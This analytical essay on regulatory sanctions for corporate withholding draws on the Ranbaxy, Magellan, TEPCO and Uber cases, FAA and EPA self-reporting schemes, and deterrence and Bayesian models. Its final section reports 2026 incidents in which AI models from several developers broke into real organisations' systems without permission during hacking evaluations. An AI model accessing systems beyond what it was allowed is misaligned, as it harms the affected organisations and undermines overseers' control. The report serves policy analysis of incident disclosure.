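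A drug case separates dishonesty from danger more clearly. In February 2009 the FDA (2009) announced that a plant in Paonta Sahib, India, owned by the generic drug company Ranbaxy, had falsified data and test results, and it stopped reviewing applications that depended on the plant's data. At the time, the agency had no evidence that the affected drugs were substandard and had identified no health risk from Ranbaxy's products on the market, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *FDA takes regulatory action against Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant*. An import alert had already kept the plant's products out of the United States since the previous September, but the FDA stopped its reviews because of the falsification.

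The Paonta Sahib plant was still on the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* in August 2026, more than 17 years later. The list then had only 11 firms, 5 of them out of business, and its revision history shows no additions since 2011. Either few companies now give the FDA cause to use the policy, or the agency prefers other methods.

### Why Magellan kept its permission

Magellan Diagnostics, a Massachusetts company that made LeadCare machines for measuring lead in blood, withheld information about a malfunction while the FDA was deciding whether to let it sell a new model, LeadCare Ultra. In 2013 the FDA asked for further tests of the model at different temperatures and humidities. During those tests, in June, an employee found that the machine could understate the lead in a sample analysed soon after it was prepared. Senior executives knew by the next day. The FDA cleared the machine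 in August, and Magellan began selling it in December.

Customers discovered the fault themselves in 2014. Magellan told them that it had only recently identified the problem, and in November advised them to let samples stand for 24 hours, which contradicted the FDA-cleared instructions. It filed its first malfunction report in April 2015. Its 2013 studies had found the same fault in LeadCare II, its best-selling machine, but it did not try to report this until November 2016, after Meridian Bioscience had bought Magellan for $66 million. The FDA did not receive that report until 2017. When the agency asked when Magellan had discovered the fault, the company sent a false timeline that left out the 2013 studies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Magellan Diagnostics Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $42 Million*. Prosecutors estimated that tens of thousands of children and other patients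 had received falsely low results.

The FDA also missed a chance to learn more, since Magellan received no response to its April 2015 report. RAPS's *FDA Warns of False Results With Common Lead Test* reported that the agency's head of devices nevertheless complained that the company had not mentioned the risk when the FDA reviewed another model, LeadCare Plus, that year.

Magellan pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours in 2024. It had to pay a $21.8 million fine, $10.9 million in forfeiture and at least $9.3 million to patients, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for Concealing Malfunction in Lead Testing Devices* (2024). Prosecutors deferred more serious fraud charges for two years, while an independent monitor oversaw the company. By March 2025, three of its executives had also pleaded guilty, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Third Magellan Diagnostics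 Exec Pleads Guilty Over Lead-Test Device Defect* (2025).

Magellan lost permission for only one use of its LeadCare II machines. In May 2017, the FDA advised doctors to stop using them to test blood drawn from a vein, but according to its recall record, they could still test blood from a finger prick. Most customers used finger-prick blood, and Magellan estimated that only 5% to 8% tested blood from a vein, so the FDA could stop the dangerous use and leave the machines in place for most customers.

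A wider ban would also have hurt patients. LeadCare II was the only lead test cleared for use in doctors' offices and clinics, and it accounted for more than half of all blood lead tests in the country. Without it, many of Magellan's customers would have had to send samples to a laboratory to keep testing, whereas Philips' customers could turn to other manufacturers. This fits the exceptions in the FDA's policies for necessary products and sole suppliers, but the agency did not give it as its reason.

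These points better explain why LeadCare II stayed on sale than why the FDA did not freeze Magellan's new applications. The company had left a known fault out of one application and, by the FDA's account, had not conveyed the risk in another. This looks very much like the pattern of omissions that the Application Integrity Policy describes, yet Magellan does not appear on the FDA's list or in its record of additions. The agency instead sent a warning letter in October 2017 about the missing reports and unauthorised changes to the machines (FDA, 2017).

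The endoscope manufacturer Olympus was also fined for unfiled reports, but it later lost access to the US market for some products over manufacturing quality. In 2018 it pleaded guilty to failing to report serious infections connected to its duodenoscopes, flexible instruments that doctors pass into the small intestine, while it continued to sell them. It was fined $80 million and had to forfeit $5 million, according to Fierce Biotech's *Olympus Medical pleads guilty to not filing FDA duodenoscope infection reports*. The FDA (2023) again accused the company of breaking reporting rules, along with manufacturing quality rules. When the agency blocked imports of some Olympus devices in June 2025, it cited only the quality violations, according to the FDA's *Import Alerts for Certain Olympus Medical Devices Manufactured in Japan*.

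## Should withholding alone cost a company its permission?

Most of the regulators described so far could point to a dangerous product or skipped safety work when they withdrew permission, so they didn't have to decide whether withholding was enough by itself. The argument that it should be enough has four premises:

1. The regulator must rely on the company's reports.
2. Withholding one material fact is evidence that the company is withholding others.
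3. Nobody can judge a product's safety from reports they cannot trust.
4. A suspension is reversible and proportionate.

Therefore, withholding justifies a suspension even if the product may be safe. The argument does not extend to revocation, which is much harder to reverse.

### Whether the regulator has other sources

Regulators do have other sources. Another agency told the California DMV what Cruise had left out, and employees reported Ancure's manufacturer to the FDA. But a regulator can't count on such help. The employees' letter about Ancure came more than a year after the FDA had approved the device. Outsiders also tend to know only that something is missing, so the regulator has to go back to the company for the details. The premise that regulators depend on companies for information is weakest where an authority can collect the evidence itself, for instance through a live data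 feed from every vehicle, and there it has less reason to suspend a company for withholding.

### What one omission reveals

Honest companies leave things out by mistake, so the significance of one omission depends on how often they do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of licensed companies habitually conceal bad news. The regulator catches 60% of these companies withholding a material fact, and 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 companies, it catches 60 of the 100 habitual concealers and 45 of the other 900. The chance that a company it has caught is a habitual concealer is therefore 60 in 105, or about 57%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

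P(concealer | withheld) = (0.60 × 0.10) / (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) ≈ 0.57

One omission has raised the probability from 10% to 57%, which is a good reason to investigate. But if the regulator suspended all 105 companies, 45 of them would not be habitual concealers. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Probability that the company habitually conceals |
|---|---|
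| None | 57% |
| Only 2% of companies are habitual concealers | 20% |
| The regulator also catches 20% of the other companies withholding | 25% |
| The regulator catches the same company twice, in unrelated incidents | 94% |

Vague reporting rules make honest omissions more common, so an omission under such rules is weaker evidence of dishonesty. A regulator can improve its estimate by finding out who knew the missing fact. An omission is stronger evidence if a senior lawyer had called the fact the biggest issue that morning than if nobody in the company had noticed it. The jump to 94% also supports waiting for a pattern, as the FDA generally does under its Application Integrity Policy.

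Economists have a more general reason to distrust silence. Suppose companies can either prove their product's safety score, from 1 to 10, or say nothing. If the regulator assumes that silent companies are average, every company with a 6 or more will publish its score. The remaining companies now average 3, so those with a 4 or 5 publish too. This continues until only companies with a 1 have nothing to gain by publishing. Milgrom (1981) showed in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers in such a model expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

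Real people are more trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a simple game in which one player, the sender, had private information and could disclose it to another, the receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and those who expected more trust had more reason to stay silent. A VoxEU article on voluntary disclosure concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what silence can mean.

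Officials may behave differently from participants in a laboratory game, but serious incidents are rare, so officials may get little of the feedback that would teach them to be suspicious. A rule that penalises withholding could make up for this. But the theory also assumes that the receiver knows there is something to disclose, and the rule can't ensure that. A regulator notices when a company refuses to answer a question, but may not notice when an accident report that seems complete leaves out the worst part.

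### From a doubtful report to a doubtful product

A company that conceals things may still make a safe product. To continue the example, suppose that 30% of habitual concealers are hiding a dangerous defect, compared with 5% of other companies. Discovering the omission more than doubles the chance that the company is hiding one, from 7.5% to about 19%, but the product is still probably safe.

In most permit systems, however, the regulator doesn't have to believe that the product is dangerous. The company has to show that it is safe, and can't do so with evidence the regulator has good reason to doubt. The real weakness of the premise is that doubt about one report does not spread equally to all the others. A company that misstates its sales figures has given little reason to distrust its crash tests, especially if a different department or an outside laboratory carried them out. But if the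 same managers approve every safety report, one omission casts doubt on all of them.

The premise also limits how long a suspension should last. Once someone independent has checked the product, the regulator no longer depends on the doubtful reports. Any further suspension is a punishment and needs a different justification.

### When disclosure pays

That justification is deterrence. Let D be everything that candid disclosure costs a company, including repairs, lost sales and any restrictions that follow. If the company withholds the facts, the regulator finds out with probability q. The company then pays D anyway, because the problem still needs fixing, plus a sanction S for having withheld. If the regulator never finds out, the company pays nothing. Withholding therefore costs q(D + S) on average, and disclosure is cheaper when:

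D < q(D + S)

D − qD < qS

S > D(1 − q)/q

If D is $20 million and the chance of detection, q, is 25%, S must exceed $60 million. If q falls to 10%, S must exceed $180 million, and if q rises to 50%, it need only exceed $20 million. Better detection therefore allows a much less severe penalty.

Small fines fail because they hardly change this calculation. Cruise's public penalties totaled just over $2.1 million. With D at $20 million, a penalty of that size would make disclosure cheaper only if the company thought its chance of being caught was above 90%. A suspension can be much more expensive. A company that earns $2 million a day from a product loses $60 million in a 30-day suspension, and that loss grows with the value of the permit, while legal caps on fines usually don't.

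This works only if the regulator treats candid companies better than those that withhold. If it also suspends every company that reports a serious incident, at the same cost of $60 million, D rises to $80 million and the extra sanction for withholding must exceed $240 million. The regulator sometimes has to suspend a candid company because its product is too dangerous, but it can limit the rise in D by lifting the suspension as soon as the company has fixed the problem. Schemes that protect companies that report themselves can lower D further.

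If the sanction S is very large, a company that has already left something out of its report may decide that correcting it is too risky. The sanction should therefore be much lower if the company corrects the report before anyone discovers the omission.

The model also treats a company as one careful decision-maker. But a manager may hide a fault to meet this month's schedule and leave long before the regulator discovers it. Larger corporate penalties do little to prevent this unless the company passes the incentive on to the people who write the reports.

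### The case for judging safety alone

A suspension also takes away the product's benefits. If a robotaxi crashes less often than human drivers, suspending it puts passengers who had no part in the concealment into more dangerous cars. A fine penalizes the company instead, and an independent monitor can supply trustworthy information while the product stays in use. On this view, safety performance should decide whether a company keeps its permission, and other penalties should deal with concealment.

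This objection is good enough to rule out automatic suspension for withholding, but it is less convincing as a reason never to suspend. Much of the evidence about safety performance comes from the company, so a regulator can't rely on the record if the company may have left out the worst incidents. Fines are often too small, for the reasons above. Monitors take time to appoint and may see only what the staff show them.

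Some sanctions do less harm to the public, such as the FDA's freeze on new applications under its Application Integrity Policy. Japan's nuclear regulator did something similar in January 2026, when it stopped the relicensing of two reactors at the Hamaoka plant after learning that the operator had fabricated data on earthquake risk (Timmer, 2026, *Japanese nuclear plant operator fabricated seismic risk data*). The reactors were waiting to restart, so the decision didn't take away electricity people were already using.

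Withholding alone can justify a suspension if the missing fact bears on whether the product should stay in use and the regulator has no quicker way to check. The suspension should end once someone independent has checked. If the product is essential, or people would replace it with something worse, the regulator should restrict or supervise it instead. Fines should be the main punishment, but where the law keeps them small, a longer suspension may be the only sanction large enough to deter withholding.

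### Uber's London licence

Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's minicab companies, must be satisfied that an operator is a "fit and proper person" to hold a licence. This test lets TfL consider a company's honesty as well as its safety. In September 2017, TfL refused to renew Uber's licence.

TfL gave several reasons, which a later High Court judgment summarised (Burnett and Supperstone, 2019, *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates’ Court*). One was that Uber had misled TfL in 2014 about how it took bookings. Another was that Uber had software called Greyball that could be used to evade regulators. TfL also found that Uber had shown a lack of corporate responsibility in matters that affected public safety, including its approach to reporting serious crimes, according to the Mayor of London's *Mayor responds to Uber petition* (2017).

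Uber's misleading account of its bookings was the ground that came closest to resting on lack of candour alone. Uber had twice told Transport for London (TfL) that it accepted each booking before passing it to a driver, but in a later employment case it argued that the driver accepted first. The order mattered because only a licensed operator could lawfully accept bookings. In its written argument in Uber's appeal, TfL called the 2014 account "full, but false in a material respect".

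The unreported crimes concerned safety more directly. In April 2017 the Metropolitan Police complained that Uber had not told them about a number of serious allegations against its drivers. Uber replied that passengers' privacy required it to let passengers decide whether to go to the police. When TfL learned of this, it asked Uber to review past complaints. The review covered 2,516 drivers' accounts, and TfL immediately suspended 221 drivers on public safety grounds. The result supports the premise that one omission can point to others, although TfL was searching where it already expected to find problems.

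Refusing Uber's licence did not immediately stop the service, because the company could keep operating until it had exhausted its appeals (Ames, 2017). Uber protested on behalf of 3.5 million users and more than 40,000 drivers, but those users and drivers could still use the app during the appeal.

The refusal was still effective. Uber at first attacked the decision and suggested that TfL had "caved in" to special interest groups, according to *Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018) by Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers represented TfL. By the hearing in June 2018, Uber had accepted that the refusal was justified, changed its governance and appointed new directors. The Chief Magistrate granted a 15-month licence instead of the usual five-year one, on the condition that an independent procedure check whether Uber's systems worked. People who prefer monitoring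 to suspension would probably have chosen much the same remedy.

Between August 2018 and January 2019, 24 people fraudulently used Uber drivers' accounts to carry passengers on 14,788 trips. Uber's first notice to Transport for London (TfL), in November 2018, did not mention fraud. An update in May 2019 gave the impression that Uber had fixed the problem, although Uber was still investigating. TfL refused a new licence in November 2019, and Uber again kept operating during its appeal, subject to 20 conditions, according to TfL's *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper*.

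The judge who heard that appeal at Westminster Magistrates' Court (2020) agreed that the forms were incomplete and had misled TfL. He put this down to "misplaced optimism" and internal confusion, found no evidence of a cover-up, and granted an 18-month licence. Regulatory breaches had fallen from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to 4 in the second quarter of 2020. Gouriet and Holland, barristers who had represented taxi drivers in the case, stressed in *Uber and the fit and proper person test* how many serious breaches Uber had committed during what was supposed to be a probationary licence.

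The judge's finding shows how the Bayesian calculation could mislead. Two unrelated omissions would make habitual concealment very likely, but Uber's omissions may have had a shared cause, such as poor internal communication. A regulator should therefore find out why a company keeps leaving things out before it infers dishonesty. It may still need to act in the meantime, and the judge thought minimising a problem was a greater evil than overstating it.

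### TEPCO's reactors

A Japanese case comes closer to a suspension for withholding alone. In July 2000, a former employee of an inspection contractor told the government that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had falsified inspection records at its nuclear plants. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), did not make the matter public until August 2002, according to the Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Third Review Meeting* (2004). The alleged falsifications were about ten years old, and TEPCO had not kept enough of its records. Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* reported that some sources claimed TEPCO had destroyed them.

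The regulator first asked about two incidents. By August 2002 there were 29 suspected cases, according to TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events*. TEPCO's *Report on the Investigation into Inspection and Maintenance Problems* (2002) concluded that the company had acted improperly in 16 of them but that none involved a safety problem.

Many of the records concerned cracks. The rules required equipment to match its original condition and did not specify how much wear was acceptable. According to Kuroda (2004), a TEPCO manager, in *Lesson Learned from TEPCO Nuclear Power Scandal*, the company's engineers came to believe that they didn't have to report a fault unless it was an immediate danger. When NISA told other utilities to check their records, some reported cracks too, but the agency found no falsification. Unreported cracks were therefore weak evidence that a company was dishonest, much weaker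 than falsified records.

Worse, it later emerged that in 1991 and 1992, workers at Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant had injected air into the containment vessel, which is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident, to make it appear to leak less. They did this during official tests that government inspectors attended, so the regulator still relied on TEPCO even when it inspected the plant directly.

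In October 2002 NISA ordered the reactor to shut down for a year. The company's president called this "an extremely severe sanction" (TEPCO, 2002). NISA based the order on the falsified tests rather than on a finding that the reactor was dangerous. A new test later showed that the leak rate was within the limit, though this does not establish what it had been in 1991.

NISA also called for leak tests at all 17 of TEPCO's reactors. Because of these and other checks, all of them were out of operation in April 2003. NISA had already decided that the cracks posed no immediate risk, and the separate Nuclear Safety Commission agreed after its own analysis. But NISA had first announced its view of the 29 cases only a day after TEPCO gave it a final safety analysis. NISA had good reason to want independent tests, especially of containment vessels, since TEPCO had already falsified test results for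 one.

Analysts expected the scandal to cost about $1.1 billion in the financial year to March 2004, including $830 million for replacement fuel, according to NS Energy. The trade minister warned that he could not rule out a summer blackout, VOA reported. The anti-nuclear newsletter Nuke Info Tokyo pointed out in *All 17 of TEPCO's units shut down* that there had been no blackout during the three weeks when all of TEPCO's reactors were shut down. TEPCO had only five reactors running by mid-August, but it avoided a shortage by restarting other power stations, buying electricity and asking customers to use less.

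Safety checks did not determine when the reactors could restart. Kuroda recalled that local officials told TEPCO they would keep the reactors closed until they trusted the company again, "even if technical safety is assured". Their anger was understandable, but no test could show when TEPCO had regained their trust. The year-long closure of Unit 1 had a similar problem because its length did not depend on how soon the reactor passed a leak test. The shutdowns for testing are easier to justify because they gave the regulator evidence independent of TEPCO's old records.

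The government later concluded that its penalties had been too weak, and raised the maximum for companies to as much as 100 times that for individuals. A company could still avoid penalties by disclosing late. TEPCO went on to admit more falsifications, including a faked test of an emergency cooling pump in 1992, but it was likely to escape punishment because a three-year time limit had passed, according to Dawn's *Japan firm admits it falsified data at N-plants*.

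The shutdowns also did not make TEPCO candid about every danger. In 2012 it admitted that it had known before the previous year's tsunami that Fukushima Daiichi's defences were inadequate. It had played down the risk partly from a "latent fear that plant shutdown would be required" until it improved them, according to Yahoo News' *Fukushima operator admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012). In the deterrence model, TEPCO feared D, the loss from admitting the danger. A harsher penalty for concealment might have outweighed that fear. A regulator might also have reduced it by letting the plant keep running under temporary protections while TEPCO built better defences, but this would have been safe only if those protections had been good enough to withstand the tsunami.

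## Protection for companies that report their own failures

As well as punishing concealment, a regulator can encourage candour by reducing or waiving penalties for people or companies that report failures promptly and fully. American aviation has used this kind of protected reporting since 1975.

### Three schemes in American aviation

The Aviation Safety Reporting System is open to anyone, the Aviation Safety Action Program is for the staff of participating companies, and the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program is for the companies themselves. The table draws on the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020) and *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024).

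| | Reporting System | Action Program | Disclosure Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Pilots, mechanics, cabin crew or anyone else | Employees of airlines, repair stations and other companies that have joined | Airlines, repair stations, flight schools and other certificate holders |
| Who receives the report | NASA, the space agency | A committee with company, employee and FAA members | The company's FAA inspector |
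| Deadline | 10 days after the person knew, or should have known, of the violation | At the committee's discretion; none if the report is the only source | 24 hours after detection, and before the FAA finds out |
| What the FAA waives | Fines and suspensions, but not the finding of a violation | All action against the employee | All action against the company |
| What is excluded | Deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, lack of competence, and people with a violation in the past five years | Reckless or intentional violations, crimes, drugs, alcohol and intentional falsification | Reckless or intentional violations, doubts about the company's qualification and, ordinarily, anything associated with an accident or incident |

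NASA keeps the reporter's identity from the regulator, the FAA, by removing identifying details from each report. It stamps the date on a slip with the reporter's name and returns the slip without keeping a copy. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, the pilot can produce the slip to avoid a fine or suspension. NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names intact.

In the Action Program, the committee tries to agree on a remedy, such as retraining. The company can't use an accepted report to discipline the employee. If a report involves a crime, drugs, alcohol or falsification, the FAA may use all of it as evidence. If the committee excludes a report for some other reckless or intentional act, the FAA may start its own investigation using only basic facts from the report, such as the date, the flight and the apparent violation.

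Under the Disclosure Program, a company reports a violation in stages. In its first notice, the company describes the violation and confirms that it has stopped. A written report is due within 10 business days, and a complete one within 30 calendar days. The complete report must cover the causes, the evidence and a schedule of corrections. The company later audits its corrections, and the FAA closes the case only when it is satisfied with them.

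Reporting still carries a risk, because the FAA can use all of a rejected report as evidence against the company. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warned that the agency could also shut down a company that reported itself if the agency doubted that the company was qualified. But courts can hold the FAA to its promises. AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58* (2009) described a federal appeals case in which an individual successfully claimed protection under the program.

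Only the Action Program lists falsification as a separate exclusion, but the other two schemes would normally exclude it as a deliberate act. Aircraft manufacturers have their own version of the Disclosure Program, and the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016) expressly excludes falsified applications, reports and records.

### Just culture, for pilots and for companies

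These exclusions reflect the principle of just culture, under which an organisation does not punish honest errors but does punish recklessness and concealment. The FAA defines reckless conduct as "gross disregard for or deliberate indifference to safety", and intentional conduct as an act the person knows is prohibited. In 2023 a company's violation had to be inadvertent to qualify for protection, according to AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023). The 2024 rules are slightly looser, requiring only that the violation was neither reckless nor intentional. This could protect a company that deliberately adopted a maintenance schedule without knowing that the schedule broke a rule.

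The principle suits pilots well. A pilot who misreads an altitude gains nothing from the mistake and could die from it. The error is usually over by the time the pilot reports it, and the pilot may be the only person who knows about it.

A company's error may continue for months and earn money throughout. Magellan sold its lead-testing machines for more than three years after its own studies had found the fault. Even if the original error was honest, keeping the product on sale without telling anyone was a choice. A just culture for companies therefore has to separate the error from what the company did after discovering it. The Disclosure Program does this to some extent, since it gives a company 24 hours to report, compared with 10 days for a pilot, and requires the company to stop the violation immediately.

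The FAA has not always enforced that requirement. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2010), which handles disclosures from federal whistleblowers, sent the President and Congress a report confirming that the FAA had, for the second time, knowingly let Southwest Airlines disclose a violation of a mandatory safety order and keep carrying passengers in the unsafe aircraft. The airline therefore got the benefits of reporting the violation without first correcting it.

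A later FAA investigation found that the office overseeing Southwest had wrongly accepted several events into a voluntary disclosure programme, including two accidents in 2019. An FAA inspector and three other whistleblowers made the allegations, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *FAA Rushed Oversight of Accidents Caused by Pilot Error* (2022). An official who works closely with a company may become too willing to forgive it, so someone outside that relationship should check which reports the regulator accepts.

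A company's report of its own failure also doesn't automatically protect its employees. The Disclosure Program covers an employee only if a fault in the company's procedures led directly to the violation and the employee reported the violation to the company immediately. Without a separate scheme to protect them, employees might have good reason to keep quiet about a failure their employer would be willing to disclose.

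### Leniency without weaker deterrence

It may seem that forgiving people who confess must encourage violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that it need not. In their basic model, an authority inspects people with probability p and imposes a sanction s on anyone it finds has broken the rule. A violator therefore expects to lose ps. The authority then offers a smaller but certain sanction, r, to anyone who confesses, and sets it so that:

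r = ps

Suppose the full fine is $1 million and the chance of inspection is 10%. A company that confesses pays $100,000, which is also the average cost of staying silent, so a slightly smaller fine for confessing would make confession the better choice. Deterrence hardly changes, because breaking the rule costs about as much as before, and the authority no longer has to inspect companies that confess. If 100 of 1,000 companies break the rule and confess, and each inspection costs $10,000, the authority inspects 90 companies instead of 100 and saves $100,000.

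The authority can't stop inspecting altogether, because if p were zero, r would also have to be zero and the rule would deter nobody. The FAA inspects companies but sets r at zero for accepted reports, apart from the cost of the corrections. In the model, setting r at zero would let a company break the rule, keep the profit and report itself without penalty. The FAA largely prevents this by excluding intentional violations, but its leniency may still weaken a company's incentive to spend money on preventing honest mistakes.

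The basic model has only one kind of violation, so a confession can't be partial. It also assumes that the authority never examines people who confess. The model can show how to set a discount for a complete report, but not whether real reports are complete.

### What happened after companies confessed

The best evidence comes from pollution control. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find their own violations, disclose them promptly, correct them and take steps to prevent a repeat. The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm.

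Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, compared facilities that had disclosed violations under this policy with similar ones that had not. They matched each facility with others in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The matched sample had 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had disclosed violations. They compared how the two groups changed from two years before the disclosure to five years after it.

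Accidental and other unusual releases of toxic chemicals fell by 20% at facilities that had reported their own failures, compared with the others. Facilities in the sample had averaged 1.7 such releases a year, so this was a drop of about 0.35. Inspections under the Clean Air Act fell by 17%.

The improvement was concentrated at facilities with no recent violations, where both releases and inspections fell by 23%. Facilities with worse records showed no statistically significant change in either. The evidence that the two groups differed in releases was borderline (p = 0.06). The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), concluded that firms that disclosed violations had also improved their compliance, and that the reduced scrutiny appeared to be warranted.

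This is good evidence that disclosing violations can identify companies likely to behave well, but weaker evidence that it improves their behavior. A new safety manager might both disclose old violations and prevent new spills, and matching facilities on their past records wouldn't control for this. The facilities also reported their own toxic releases, so a company that became better at hiding spills would appear to have improved.

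Companies mostly disclosed minor violations. *Big field, small potatoes* found that disclosed violations were more likely to concern reporting requirements, and less likely to concern emissions, than those found through ordinary enforcement. *Corporate self policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that had used the policy with a random sample of 551 that had been caught instead, and also found that companies mainly used it to disclose violations of reporting requirements. This may be partly because the policy excludes violations that cause serious harm.

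The second study found no evidence that inspections led more companies to report themselves. Toffel and Short cited earlier research in which recently scrutinised facilities were more likely to do so. The disagreement matters because, in Kaplow and Shavell's model, the threat of inspection makes people report themselves.

Aviation has less evidence of this kind. Toffel and Short quoted a 2004 GAO finding that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for evaluating the Reporting System, almost three decades after it began. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action* (2009) audited the Action Program after an FAA inspector complained about a fatal accident. In 2006 a mechanic was killed while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. Within 24 hours the pilots asked for protection, and the programme accepted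 the case. An audit like this can show that officials misapplied the rules, but it can't measure how many accidents the other reports prevented.

Nor can protection produce reports of events that nobody has recognised, such as the harm that American hospitals overlooked.

### Selective confession

The main objection to these schemes is that a company can get leniency by reporting minor failures while hiding its worst ones. It gains a reputation for honesty, and inspectors may visit less often. Some EPA staff shared this suspicion. One inspector told Toffel and Short that a facility that made a mistake in one area was probably making mistakes in others, though another said she would trust a company more if it had confessed.

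Toffel and Short found that regulators reduced inspections only for companies with good records, but a company may have a good record because it hides its violations well. Such a company might have a 30% chance of being caught over a serious hidden fault, which would cost it $10 million. If confessing to minor faults reduces inspections by 23%, and the chance of detection falls in proportion, that chance drops to about 23%. The confessions would then save the company an expected $690,000 or so by making the serious fault less likely to be found.

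Defenders of protected reporting can reply that an incomplete report loses its protection, but the FAA's rules only partly support this. In the Action Program, the committee can reopen a closed case if new evidence shows that it should have excluded the report, for example because of intentional falsification. But the rules define falsification as a knowingly false statement about a material fact, so a carefully worded half-truth might not qualify.

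The company scheme is weaker still. If the FAA closes a case and later discovers that the company had committed the same or similar violations before reporting, the FAA reopens the case only if the company failed to carry out the agreed corrections. As written, this rule protects both an honest company that missed some of its earlier violations and one that knew about fifty and reported five, although a deliberately false report could still bring a criminal charge.

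The reply would be convincing if the rules distinguished between these two companies. A company that discovers more violations and promptly corrects its report should keep its protection, but one that knowingly left out a material fact should lose protection for everything in the report. The regulator would also have to inspect some companies that confess, even though this would give up part of the savings in Kaplow and Shavell's model, because otherwise it would rarely learn which kind of company it was dealing with.

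### What would carry over to AI developers

The aviation schemes depend on a regulator that can impose penalties and waive them. Most AI models need no licence, and a developer gains nothing from leniency if no authority can penalise the company. Where several authorities have jurisdiction, leniency from one may not bind the others, just as Boeing's agreement with the Justice Department did not bind the FAA.

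Anonymity would also be harder to provide. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft through the same airspace, so NASA can remove a name and still publish a useful account. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so a detailed description of an incident might identify the developer. A regulator would not have hundreds of comparable cases from which to learn whose self-reports to trust. Near misses might provide more cases, and developers would have less to lose by reporting them.

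The FAA can waive its own penalties, but not a passenger's injury claim. Cruise's settlement with the injured pedestrian was reportedly several times its public penalties, so waiving those penalties would have removed only a small part of what it stood to lose. Any safe harbour for AI developers would therefore have to cover private claims too. Full immunity would be unfair to injured people, who never agreed to it. A better model is the Action Program's rule for most excluded reports, which keeps the report itself out of evidence but lets investigators establish the same facts independently. Under a similar rule, injured people could still use the developer's logs to prove their case.

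The Disclosure Program's timetable would be easier to copy, since an AI developer could give notice within a day and explain the causes later. But the program is mainly for violations that a company discovers before they contribute to an accident, so Cruise could not ordinarily have used such a scheme after its car dragged a pedestrian. Developers would need to be required to report serious failures, with protection mainly for the near misses and smaller violations that came before them.

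## How AI developers disclosed their incidents in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had entered or used other organisations' computer systems without permission, mostly during training and testing. No regulator had licensed these models, so the developers had no permit to lose, but they held most of the records, as Cruise had. Some of the affected organisations did not know about the incidents until the developer told them.

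### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, publicly reported a security incident in mid-July 2026. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own unreleased models had caused the incident while it was testing their hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", as quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026).

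The explanation did not satisfy everyone, and Combs (2026) reported calls for more transparency in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* On 26 August, OpenAI gave a longer account in a technical report, published with *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The independent evaluator METR released its own investigation the same day, so readers could compare OpenAI's account with an outside one, although METR presumably needed OpenAI's records to write it. After Cruise's collision, the most detailed account of what the company knew came from a law firm that Cruise and GM had hired.

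OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act on developers of general-purpose models. The Commission said nobody had filed a formal report about a separate incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language.

### One fault and four disclosures

The company Irregular tests AI models' hacking abilities for their developers. In May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into real organisations' systems during its tests. OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left a supposedly simulated test environment connected to the internet. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular later attributed all four companies' breaches to a single issue. Irregular had notified the developers concerned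 in late July.

The developers then disclosed their incidents separately. Anthropic published its report on 30 July, and by August the incidents at OpenAI and Meta were also public. Google's were the last to become public. On 18 September, 50 days after Anthropic's report, Bloomberg reported that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems.

Each company could describe its own incident accurately and still leave the public with the wrong idea. As Constantin points out, four developers losing control of four models looks like evidence about what the models can do, whereas one badly configured environment looks like a problem with a supplier. The shared cause was a material fact because an official might want limits on the models in the first case, but an inspection of the vendor and a list of its other customers in the second.

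It is harder to say who should have disclosed the connection between the incidents. A vendor that works for competing companies would not normally tell one customer about another's test results, so a developer may have known only about its own incident. Irregular knew that the incidents were connected, but it confirmed this for all four developers only after Google's incident became public. A journalist had linked the other three to Irregular in August.

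### Anthropic's missing fourth incident

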